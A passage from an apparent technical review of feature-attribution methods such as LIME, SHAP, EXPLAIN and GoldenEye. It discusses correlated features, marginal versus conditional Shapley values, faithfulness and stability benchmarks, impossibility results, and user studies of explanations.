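Pairwise scores can describe overlapping relations. Suppose a credit score contains one product of income and age and another of age and debt. If the features are independent, the pairwise score is zero for income with debt and usually nonzero for the other two pairs. In a grouping, each feature can belong to only one group, so the grouping must either put all three features together or separate age from income or debt.

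The scores also have a size and a sign, and they can differ between instances. In the example, A1 and A2 reinforce each other in (1,0,0,1) and are redundant in (0,0,1,0), but GoldenEye returns the same groups for both instances.

Users of an interaction index can choose which output to explain, whereas GoldenEye always works with labels. If a classifier outputs 1 when A1 + A2 ≥ 1, the index for the instance (1,1) is zero for the sum but −1/4 for the label. GoldenEye loses fidelity when it separates these features, which agrees with the nonzero index for the label. But Henelius and colleagues define interaction differently from the index, as dependence between features within a class.

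A user can combine the approaches by running GoldenEye first and then treating each group as one player in SHAP. In the example, this halves the number of coalitions from 16 to 8. It also changes the Shapley values for (1,0,0,1), even though the classifier and the prediction are the same. The total for A2 and A3 falls from 5/12 to 3/8, and A1 rises from 1/3 to 3/8. With Banzhaf values, merging two features never changes their total, which stays at 3/8 here, but A1 still rises from 5/16 to 3/8.

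## Correlated features and inputs that could not occur

The example classifier's features are independent, so replacing any value produces another of the 16 possible inputs. Features in real data usually depend on each other. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. After someone shuffles the pregnancy column, the model has to evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so nothing during training constrained the model's output for them. Using a model on inputs unlike any in its training data is extrapolation, and all four methods can cause it, though they break different relations between features:

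- EXPLAIN changes one value at a time, so it breaks only the relations that involve the hidden feature.
- Kernel SHAP takes all the replacement values for a coalition from the same background row. This preserves the relations among the removed features but breaks their relations with the known ones.
- LIME's package for tables draws every column separately, so it also breaks the relations among the features it changes.
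- GoldenEye preserves each feature's link to the class and the links within a group, but no others.

If the classes are "diabetes" and "no diabetes", for example, both contain men and pregnant women. GoldenEye therefore also creates pregnant men whenever it puts sex and pregnancy in different groups. Its baseline, Delta, puts every feature in its own group, so the threshold for the whole search depends partly on the classifier's outputs for such inputs.

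### What flexible models do outside their data

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, the first version of the same paper, Hooker and Mentch (2019) measured the effect on permutation importance. They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a coefficient of 1, one had 0, and the others had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. In one version of the data, all the features were independent. In another, the first two, both with a coefficient of 1, had a correlation of 0.9. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 observations and ranked the features by importance.

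When the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them as the coefficients imply. When features were correlated, the forests and networks ranked the first two features above the three others with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2, while the linear models still ranked every feature correctly. The error therefore occurs only with both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination that is very common in practice.

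A smaller simulation shows how it arises. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ had no effect. The two features had a correlation of 0.9, so the 200 data points lay close to a diagonal line. Shuffling x₂ spreads the points over the whole square, including the corner where x₁ is large and x₂ is small. A tree has no data in that corner, so its prediction there comes from a leaf that extends into it from the points where both features are large or from those where both are small. Changing x₂ can move an input from one kind of leaf to the other, which changes the forest's output and makes the irrelevant feature appear important. Neural networks' outputs in the empty corners varied widely from one trained network to the next, which also raised the importance scores.

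Hooker and Mentch found a similar disagreement in real data on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high in the random forest's usual permutation importance, but quite low when they trained a new forest after each shuffle. The new forest could probably use the dataset's "feels-like" temperature instead of the measured one.

By default, LIME's package for tabular data does not draw its samples near the instance being explained. It can therefore extrapolate, despite the claim that LIME avoids this by examining the model close to real data.

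The severity of the problem depends on how the scores are used. Hooker and colleagues distinguish summarising a fixed model from estimating the relationship it was trained to learn. The forest in the smaller simulation does respond to x₂ in the empty corners, so a nonzero score describes the forest correctly and is wrong only as a statement about the data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, are stricter and call methods with unrestricted permutations flawed because of these extrapolation errors.

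### Marginal and conditional removal

For Shapley values, the dispute concerns the worth of a coalition. Let S be the set of known features, x_S their values in the instance, and X_R the remaining features, whose values a program has to draw. The two main choices are

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S].

Marginal removal draws X_R from its distribution in the whole dataset. Conditional removal draws it only from cases that match the known values. Many papers call the first "interventional" and the second "observational".

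Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that has two yes/no features and outputs A1. In the data, A2 always equals A1, and both values are equally common. For the instance (1,1), the coalitions have these expected outputs:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A1 | 1 | 1 |
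| A2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A1 and A2 | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for A2 differs. With marginal removal, learning A2 says nothing about A1, so the expected output stays at 1/2. With conditional removal, A2 = 1 reveals that A1 = 1. A Shapley value for two features is the average of what a feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

- Marginal: A1 gets ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = 0.5, and A2 gets ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.
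- Conditional: A1 gets ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, and A2 gets the same.

Hiding one value at a time, as EXPLAIN does, gives the two features scores of 0.5 and 0 with marginal removal. With conditional removal, both scores are 0 because each feature's value determines the other's.

When the correlation is weaker, less credit moves between features. Chen and colleagues use the linear model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and explain the instance (1,1,1). The marginal values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ and x₁ is independent of them, the conditional values are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. At a correlation of 0.9, these are 1, 2.45 and 2.55, so the second and third features receive almost equal credit.

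One feature can also determine another without the reverse being true, as when a postcode determines a region. *RelShap* (2026) shows for a linear model that if the program uses the first feature to fill in the second, but not the reverse, exactly half of the second feature's marginal value moves to the first.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal answer, 0.5 and 0. Conditional removal gives A2 half of the credit even though the model ignores it. Shapley's dummy axiom still holds for the conditional game, because A2 changes the value of a coalition there, but it no longer holds for the model.

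They add a causal argument, which separates a person's actual characteristics from the numbers that someone enters into the model. In the world, age and income may influence each other. Entering a different age, however, does not change the number entered for income. An experiment that sets some inputs and leaves the others alone therefore has the expected output

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

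which is marginal removal. The argument needs no knowledge of what causes what in the world, only that a model's inputs determine its output. It also reverses the usual view of SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined their values with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation. According to Janzing and colleagues, the approximation was right and the definition wrong, so attempts to bring the software closer to the definition make it worse.

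Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) made such an attempt in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. In their view, v(S) should be the best estimate of the model's output for someone who knows only the features in S. The conditional expectation has the smallest expected squared error of any such estimate. In the two-feature case, someone who learns that A2 = 1 can be certain that the output is 1, whereas marginal removal leaves the estimate at 1/2. Aas et al. consider feature independence very rare in real datasets and warn that explanations which assume it may be very wrong.

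Both sides ran experiments that assumed their conclusions. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the correct attribution of a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the formula for the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. Marginal values came closer to this than conditional ones, both on simulated data and on smartphone measurements of people's movements. Aas and colleagues took the exact conditional values as the truth and found that marginal estimates were far from them. These results show that the two kinds of value can differ considerably, but not which one a user should want.

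A second case makes the marginal answer look less obvious. Suppose the data for the example classifier contain only the eight inputs in which A2 equals A3, all equally common. For every input that can occur, the classifier then simply outputs A1. The methods give the following scores for (1,0,0,1) and class 1:

| Method | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPLAIN | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
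| LIME, default width | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| SHAP, marginal | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| SHAP, conditional | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only conditional SHAP describes what the classifier does with real inputs. EXPLAIN and LIME return the same numbers as before, because they use only the frequency of each value in its own column, which has not changed. EXPLAIN gives A2 the same importance as A1, although A2 makes no difference in any real case. Marginal SHAP gives A2 and A3 a little credit for the same reason. Separating A2 from A3 lowers GoldenEye's expected fidelity from 1 to 0.75, so GoldenEye still groups them.

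The phrase "true to the model" can therefore mean true to the whole function or true to its behavior on realistic inputs. Marginal removal is true to the whole function, including the parts that no real input reaches. An engineer studying the effect of a sensor failure needs this, because a failed sensor produces combinations of values that the training data lack, but an auditor who wants to know how a bank treats its actual applicants may not. The difference also matters if the classifier's owner wants to mislead the auditor, since outputs for unrealistic inputs need not reflect how the classifier treats real people.

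Conditional removal does not solve the auditor's problem either, because in the two-feature case it gave half the credit to A2, the feature the model ignored. If A2 were ethnicity and A1 a harmless feature that happened to coincide with it, the explanation would suggest that the model uses ethnicity directly. Sarpong and Commey distinguish the two questions behind the dispute: how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value, and how the expected prediction changes once the feature is observed.

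Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between conditional and marginal values depends on the purpose. In their simulated gene experiment, conditional values recovered more of the relevant genes when they trained the linear model with the lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. When they instead used elastic net, a penalty that lets correlated genes share weight, the model spread credit across those genes and marginal values reflected the correlations better. A researcher interested in the data can therefore change the model and keep using marginal values, which rely on a simpler kind of removal.

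Spreading credit is also a drawback when the aim is to select features. In an example from *MinShap* (2026), X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome, with independent noise at each step. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add no information about the outcome. Yet if X₁ and each noise term have a variance of 1, Shapley values divide the explained variance of 3 into 1/3 for X₁, 5/6 for X₂ and 11/6 for X₃. These values would give a laboratory looking for the smallest useful set of measurements no reason to drop X₁ or X₂.

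### Drawing replacement values that fit

Conditional removal requires the distribution of the removed features given the known ones, for every coalition. Nobody knows these distributions for real data, so a program has to estimate them. Aas and colleagues tried several ways. One assumes that all the features together follow a multivariate normal distribution, which gives the conditional distributions by formula. Another uses similar rows from the training data:

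1. Measure the distance between the instance and each training row, using only the known features.
2. Give each row a weight that falls with this distance.
3. Fill in the removed features from the rows with the largest weights, run the model on the results, and take the weighted average of the outputs.

This works well when few features are known, but when many are known, hardly any rows are close. The researchers therefore also combined the two approaches, using similar rows when up to three features were known and the normal distribution when more were known. The next table gives the mean absolute error for boosted trees on ten skewed features, measured against the exact conditional values.

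| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP with marginal removal | 1.182 |
| Tree SHAP | 1.181 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Similar rows | 0.307 |
| Combination | 0.199 |

A version of Tree SHAP meant to account for some dependence between features did practically no better than marginal removal. The combination reduced the error by more than 80%, which is a strong result for anyone who has already decided to use conditional values.

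The choice between conditional and marginal estimates can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues applied both methods to a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. The two methods largely agreed on features that were almost independent of the rest. For one customer, however, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under the conditional estimate lowered it most under marginal Kernel SHAP. The true conditional values are unknown, so the example shows that the methods disagree but not how large either method's error is.

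In 2026, theory and software still differ on which Shapley values to treat as standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which uses large pretrained models for tables to help estimate conditional values, describes them as the standard formulation. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software such as Tree SHAP default to marginal removal. A user who reads about conditional values may therefore get marginal ones without noticing. Packages for conditional removal include xplainfi and shapr, which grew out of the work by Aas and colleagues. According to *Semiparametric Inference*, neither package provides confidence intervals with established guarantees for conditional Shapley importances.

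Recent comparisons do not settle which kind works better in practice. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated explanations of models trained on a diabetes dataset, changing only the random numbers. The three most important features were the same in 83.9% of comparisons between two runs with conditional removal and in 77.0% with marginal removal. But the conditional method used 1,000 random samples, while the marginal one used 100 background rows and 256 coalitions, and the paper warns that the comparison does not isolate the effect of conditioning. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the variant that analysts rated clearest draws every removed feature separately, as LIME does. It also produces the most unrealistic inputs, so explanations that people find clear may be based on inputs that could never occur.

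### Retraining, grouping and causal order

Training a new model avoids extrapolation because the researcher can test it on real, unaltered rows. Hooker and Mentch compared conditional replacement in the original model with several versions of retraining, such as dropping or shuffling a feature before training. All of these methods ranked the features in nearly the same order. Hooker and colleagues recommend drawing conditional replacements and then retraining, which they call "essentially the gold standard". ASTRID also trains new classifiers. In the second case above, these can learn to use A1 alone, so Henelius and colleagues' test would not show a need to keep A2 with A3.

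Retraining describes a new classifier instead of the original one. It also makes correlated features look unimportant, since each can replace the other. In a linear model, two features with a correlation of 0.9 each keep only 19% of the importance they would have if they were independent. One of these features with a coefficient of 1 then ranks below an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.5, which scores 25% on the same scale. Conditional permutation also makes correlated features look unimportant. Hooker and Mentch therefore advise also removing features in pairs, which takes many more runs.

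Grouping correlated features requires no new model and no estimate of conditional distributions. Aas and colleagues measure the dependence between two features by how often both features rank two customers in the same order, merge strongly dependent features into clusters, and add up the Shapley values in each cluster. On the mortgage data, this reduced 28 features to 12 groups. The measure can miss relations that do not steadily rise or fall, such as a risk that is high for both the youngest and the oldest drivers.

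Adding up the values of a group's members afterwards can give a different result from treating the group as one player from the start. In the second case above, the marginal values of A2 and A3 add up to 1/12, even though the pair never affects a real prediction. If the program always replaces A2 and A3 together, the pair gets zero and A1 gets 1/2, with either marginal or conditional removal. The two kinds of removal agree whenever the groups are independent of each other, because the program then never combines values that could not occur together. However, grouping hides which member of a group the model uses. An auditor who finds that a group with both postcode and ethnicity matters still has to test the two separately.

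Causal variants divide the credit according to cause and effect in the world. Asymmetric Shapley values, which reveal causes before their effects, require both a causal diagram and conditional removal. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) points out that the symmetric and asymmetric versions are identical with marginal removal, because treating the features as independent removes the relations that the causal order describes.

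In the two-feature case, the attributions then depend on the diagram. If A1 causes A2, A1 comes first and gets 0.5, while A2 gets 0, the same as with marginal removal. If A2 causes A1, A2 gets 0.5 and A1 gets 0, even though the model uses only A1.

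## Whether the explanations are faithful, stable and in agreement

An explanation can match its definition exactly and still give the reader a wrong idea of the classifier. It is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does. To test faithfulness, researchers use models whose workings they know, or they delete the features that an explanation ranks highest. They also run a method repeatedly on the same instance to measure stability, which is a separate property.

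### Tests on known models

If researchers know which features a model uses, they can check whether an explanation finds them. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with models restricted to ten words, whereas the 2008 evaluation of EXPLAIN compared explanations with the rule behind the data. A method that misses important features in such a test has clearly failed, but one that finds them may not do as well on more complex models, because a model usually has to be simple for anyone to know how it works.

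Even when a model's rule is known, it does not always determine the correct score. The example classifier's rule does not settle whether A1's score for the instance (1,0,0,1) should be EXPLAIN's 1/2 or SHAP's 1/3. Most real applications have no known rule to compare with, as Krishna, Han and colleagues point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022).

### Deletion tests

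A deletion test works on any model:

1. Rank the features by the size of their scores.
2. Replace the top feature's value with a baseline, such as the feature's mean, and record the classifier's probability for the original class.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue to the end of the ranking.
4. Measure how fast the probability falls. A fast fall means that the features ranked highest had a large effect.

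The result depends on the baseline. For (1,0,0,1), SHAP ranks A1 first, followed by A2 and A3. With (0,0,0,0) as the baseline, replacing A1 changes the output from 1 to 0, so the explanation looks excellent. With (1,1,1,1), the same explanation looks poor, because replacing A1 has no effect, then replacing A2 changes the output to 0, and replacing A3 changes it back to 1.

Another version of the test replaces one feature at a time and correlates the changes in output with the scores. It shares EXPLAIN's weakness. For (0,0,1,0), no single replacement changes the output, so the test cannot confirm SHAP's nonzero scores, even though they reflect two real reasons for the prediction. Both versions can also create inputs that could never occur, so a fall in probability may come from extrapolation. Retraining the model without the deleted features avoids this, but Krishna and colleagues note that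 people often need explanations for models they cannot access.

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied both versions to LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one value at a time with the feature's mean and records the change in output. They trained logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees on each dataset, then grouped the models by how well they predicted. The table gives the lowest and highest group averages for instances that all three models classified correctly.

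| Measure | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with single deletions (higher is better) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Deletion in order of rank (lower is better) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Change in the explanation after small input changes (lower is better) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

Feature ablation's lead in the first row is not strong evidence that it is more faithful because, as Pereira and colleagues observe, the method and the measure use similar logic, both replacing one feature at a time. In the second row, the lead almost disappears, and the three methods' averages differ by at most about 0.04 within any group. LIME's low correlations may also come from its settings. The researchers used only 200 samples per explanation and a very narrow kernel, and they suspect that such a small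 neighbourhood contains too little information about the model.

*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) compares LIME and SHAP on a neural network trained on three synthetic datasets. It includes random scores as a baseline and gives 95% confidence intervals over ten repetitions.

| Dataset | Random scores | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.58 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.05 | 0.79 ± 0.05 |
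| Nonlinear | 0.56 ± 0.06 | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 0.62 ± 0.08 |
| Piecewise | 0.65 ± 0.03 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |

The intervals for LIME and SHAP overlap on all three datasets, so these results do not show that either method is better. The random baseline matters more for interpreting them, because a faithfulness of 0.62 on the nonlinear data is barely better than the 0.56 that random scores achieve.

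### Repeating the run

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 instances from four datasets. For each instance, they counted how many of the top features had scores that hardly overlapped with one another across the runs. If the count is three, a user can rely on the order of the first three features. For random forests, SHAP's count was at least as high as LIME's for every instance in the customer churn and diabetes datasets, and for 96% and 74% of the instances in the other two. The results for logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines were similar.

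The number of features explains part of this advantage. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, introduced LEAF, a set of measures for explanations in the form of a linear model. They tested six kinds of classifier on four datasets, explaining each of 100 instances 50 times and comparing which features ranked highest. On a dataset with ten features, SHAP chose the same features every time. Ten features have only 1,024 coalitions, fewer than the 5,000 samples that SHAP could use, so it could evaluate every coalition instead of sampling at random. On the datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, SHAP had to sample coalitions, and its explanations varied too. Amparore and colleagues concluded that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME.

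Another part of the difference in stability comes from how much computation each method used. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a random forest's predictions for 120 people in a census dataset with 12 features. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and LIME's scores for age were about five times as noisy as SHAP's. But SHAP made 60,000 calls to the classifier (1,500 coalitions with 40 background rows each), while LIME made 5,000. Since sampling noise usually falls with the square root of the number of samples, LIME's scores for age would be only about 1.5 times as noisy if it made as many calls as SHAP.

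The type of classifier also affects how stable the explanations are. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found LIME less stable than SHAP for models made of decision trees. On a German credit dataset, LIME's stability ranged from 0.64 for one kind of boosted trees to 0.79 for a random forest. For a neural network, *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found that LIME and SHAP both fell below its threshold for acceptable robustness, while DeepLIFT, which uses the network's internal structure, scored much higher.

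Pereira and colleagues found in their benchmark that LIME's explanations changed far less than SHAP's, which appears to contradict the studies that favour SHAP. However, they changed the input slightly before each new explanation instead of explaining the same input repeatedly. They also gave Kernel SHAP only 200 samples, for datasets with 93 features on average and 1,776 in one case, so sampling noise may account for much of the change they measured.

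Their results also show that the most stable method need not be the most faithful, because LIME changed less than Kernel SHAP but had lower correlations with the effects of deletions. Conti and colleagues give the extreme case of a method that returns the same arbitrary numbers on every run, which would be perfectly stable but give the user no information about the model. Conversely, a faithful method can look unstable if two features are about equally important. A2 and A3 have identical Shapley values in the example, so the slightest noise determines which of them ranks higher.

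None of these faithfulness or stability benchmarks includes EXPLAIN or GoldenEye. Feature ablation closely resembles EXPLAIN, but it replaces a feature's value with the mean instead of averaging the predictions over the feature's possible values. EXPLAIN has no random step, so repeating it on the same data gives the same scores. GoldenEye shuffles at random, and its groups can change between runs when a fidelity is close to the threshold.

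### What a score can reveal about nearby inputs

Some limits remain even if a method is perfectly stable. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider users who want to know how the model behaves near an instance. A loan applicant may ask whether a slightly higher income would raise her chance of approval. Their theorem applies to methods with two properties:

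- Completeness: the scores add up to the prediction's distance from the average, as in Shapley's efficiency axiom.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties. LIME and EXPLAIN are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. The theorem also requires that the feature vary continuously around the instance and that the background contain values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. Finally, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models do not.

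Suppose the user has to decide from a feature's score whether the model's output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the rising models, and sensitivity the lowest over all the falling ones. For any way of turning scores into answers, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss already achieves 1/2 for both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

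A feature's Shapley value does not determine whether the model's output rises or falls as the feature increases. Suppose a model has one feature, x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and consider the instance x = 0.5. The model f(x) = x rises everywhere and has an average output of 0, so the Shapley value is 0.5. A second model could equal 1 − x between 0.3 and 0.7, where it falls, and have low enough values elsewhere to bring its average to 0. Its output at x = 0.5 is also 0.5, so the Shapley value is the same. With one feature, the Shapley value is the output at the instance minus the average over the background, and neither determines the slope. Shapley values are linear in the model, so adding together one-feature functions like these extends the example to models with more features.

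This is a worst-case result, and many trained models could still be easy to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and compared the scores with the networks' behaviour near 20 test instances. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell in which direction a feature should change to raise the output, and whether the output reacted to the feature at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, probably because it drew its samples close to the instance. On images, every method was close to guessing.

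The same work includes a positive result for users who can state their question precisely. To find out whether the output reacts to a feature, they can try n random values of that feature within a distance δ and see whether the output ever changes. If the output is in fact constant, this test never raises a false alarm. If it changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, and never faster than L per unit of the feature, the test detects this with probability at least

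1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five calls to the classifier give a probability of 92%. The number of calls grows quickly if several features may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 calls for ten features, which is still fewer than Patel used for a single SHAP explanation.

LEAF contains a similar direct check. It uses the explanation's linear model to calculate the smallest change that should bring an instance to the boundary between the classes, then runs the classifier on the changed instance. For a fictional 49-year-old smoker, changing three features, including her blood pressure, lowered the predicted heart risk from 0.81 to 0.49, just below the boundary of 0.5. Amparore and colleagues chose this case because it worked well. On their ten-feature dataset, changes calculated from both LIME and SHAP explanations often missed the boundary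 of neural networks and support vector machines.

### When an irrelevant feature ranks first

The papers that compare Shapley values with rules raise another objection. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva count a feature as relevant only if its value belongs to a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. A set is minimal if removing any value from it would break that guarantee.

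Four yes/no features are enough for an irrelevant feature to come out on top. Take a new classifier that outputs 1 when x1 = 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1, with all 16 inputs equally likely. For the instance (0,0,0,0), the output is 0. The values x2 = x3 = x4 = 0 guarantee this, and there is no other minimal set, so x1 is irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva use a decision tree and an instance with the same single minimal set. For the new classifier, the exact scores for class 1 are as follows:

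| Method | x1 | x2, x3 and x4, each |
|---|---|---|
| EXPLAIN | 0 | −0.50 |
| LIME, default width | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.17 | −0.12 |

SHAP gives its largest score to x1, the only irrelevant feature. When nothing else is known, learning that x1 = 0 doubles the probability of class 1 from 3/16 to 3/8, and x1 stops mattering only once the other three features are known. Its Shapley value is 11/64, while each relevant feature gets −23/192. The contrast is even greater with LIME, because most of its default samples change several features. EXPLAIN gives the ranking that Huang and Marques-Silva would want, though it failed for (0,0,1,0) in the original example.

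One could reply that SHAP was never meant to measure relevance in this sense. The definition of relevance also has a weakness, because it requires a guarantee to hold for every possible input, including those that never occur. If A2 always equals A3 in the data of the original example, A1 = 1 is enough to ensure class 1 in practice, but the definition still counts A2 and A3 as relevant because the guarantee fails for inputs where they differ.

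The misranking also disappears if one keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function so that a coalition is worth 1 if its values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the new classifier, x1 then gets 0 and each of the others gets 1/3. This change works for every classifier. Every coalition that guarantees the prediction contains a minimal set, and an irrelevant feature is never part of one. Adding an irrelevant feature therefore never creates a guarantee, so such a feature always gets 0. A relevant feature creates a guarantee when it completes a minimal set, so its value is always positive.

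The change has drawbacks. The scores add up to 1 instead of the gap between the prediction and the average, and a value that raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.99 scores zero unless it helps to guarantee the class. Checking a guarantee is also hard if you can only query the model, since 20 yes/no features allow over a million inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva instead describe algorithms that apply logical reasoning to a model's structure. These require access to that structure, and Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that the reasoning can take a lot of computation.

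The counterexamples prove that misrankings exist, but they do not show how often misrankings occur in trained models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves it to later research to determine which functions have these problems.

### Disagreement between methods

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most considered two explanations to disagree if they had different top features, or if they gave the top features a different order or different signs. All but one thought the sizes of the scores were not directly comparable.

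The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets and eight models, and found that their explanations often disagreed by these standards. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

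Some disagreements are errors. Two programs that estimate the same Shapley values, using the same background data and removing features in the same way, should approach the same numbers as they take more samples. If they don't, at least one is faulty. Differences between runs of the same method are sampling noise. Patel recommends measuring this noise by repeating the explanation before attributing a change to anything else.

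The precaution made a difference in Patel's own experiment, which replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age range before the classifier received it. The experiment had six versions, with three, five or ten ranges. SHAP's score for age changed by more than its noise in all six versions, but LIME's did in only two. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the people. SHAP's score may have changed more often because Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so any change in the output has to appear in the scores. In LIME, the linear model's constant term can change instead.

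In other cases, both explanations are correct. The scores for the four-feature classifier contain no sampling error, yet EXPLAIN and SHAP disagree about the most important feature, and LIME and SHAP give x2 opposite signs. EXPLAIN's scores show that changing x2 alone could change the class. LIME's positive score for x2 describes a wide neighbourhood, in which x2 = 0 makes class 1 slightly more likely. SHAP combines both situations. Averaging the three methods' scores would produce numbers that measure none of these effects.

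Methods can also agree without being faithful. When A2 always equalled A3 in the data, EXPLAIN, LIME and marginal SHAP all gave A2 undeserved credit, because they replace a feature's values without regard to the other features.

One interviewee had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal of a loan and another in which it counted against refusal. Both could be right if they used different points of comparison. The most direct way to find out whether this applicant would have been approved without the bankruptcy was to change that entry and run the classifier again.

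## Whether the explanations help people

Tests of faithfulness and stability do not involve readers, so they cannot show whether an explanation helps people. An explanation might help someone judge how far to trust a model, predict what it will do, find its faults, or make better decisions with it. Studies need to measure these outcomes separately, because an explanation may increase a doctor's trust in a model without improving the doctor's diagnoses.

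### The 2016 experiments with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people as well as on simulated users. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, chose between two classifiers that separated texts about atheism from texts about Christianity. The first was the support vector machine that had learned to rely on words such as "Posting". The researchers trained the second after deleting many such words by hand. The first classified 94.0% of held-out newsgroup posts correctly but only 57.3% of a new collection of web pages about religion. The second got 88.6% and 69.0%, so anyone who went by accuracy on the posts would have picked the worse classifier.

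Each worker saw explanations from both classifiers for six posts, with at most six words per explanation. Workers were good at picking the cleaned classifier, and they did best when SP-LIME had chosen the posts. Each combination of methods had 100 workers, but the comparison was again with the greedy method. No group saw the posts and predictions without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped.

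Another group tried to improve the original classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each saw ten explanations, and the researchers retrained a classifier for each person without the marked words. New workers then repeated the process in two more rounds. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes in total. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers were not experts in machine learning and didn't know those pages existed.

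The best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf was in snow and no husky was, so it learned to detect snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then the same predictions with LIME explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

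Everyone saw the photographs twice, so some students might have noticed the snow on the second look even without the explanations. The classifier was also so bad that lower trust was bound to be the right response. A fuller test would include a good classifier, to check whether explanations lower trust in that too. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 study was not such a test, because they asked people how they would divide credit, not what an explanation enabled them to do.

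### Trust and approval among clinicians

Many recent studies survey clinicians' opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports increased their trust in a heart-rhythm model. They did not rate predictions without the reports, so there is no baseline for comparison. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports favourable ratings of SHAP from five clinicians, but warns against treating them as evidence of clinical benefit.

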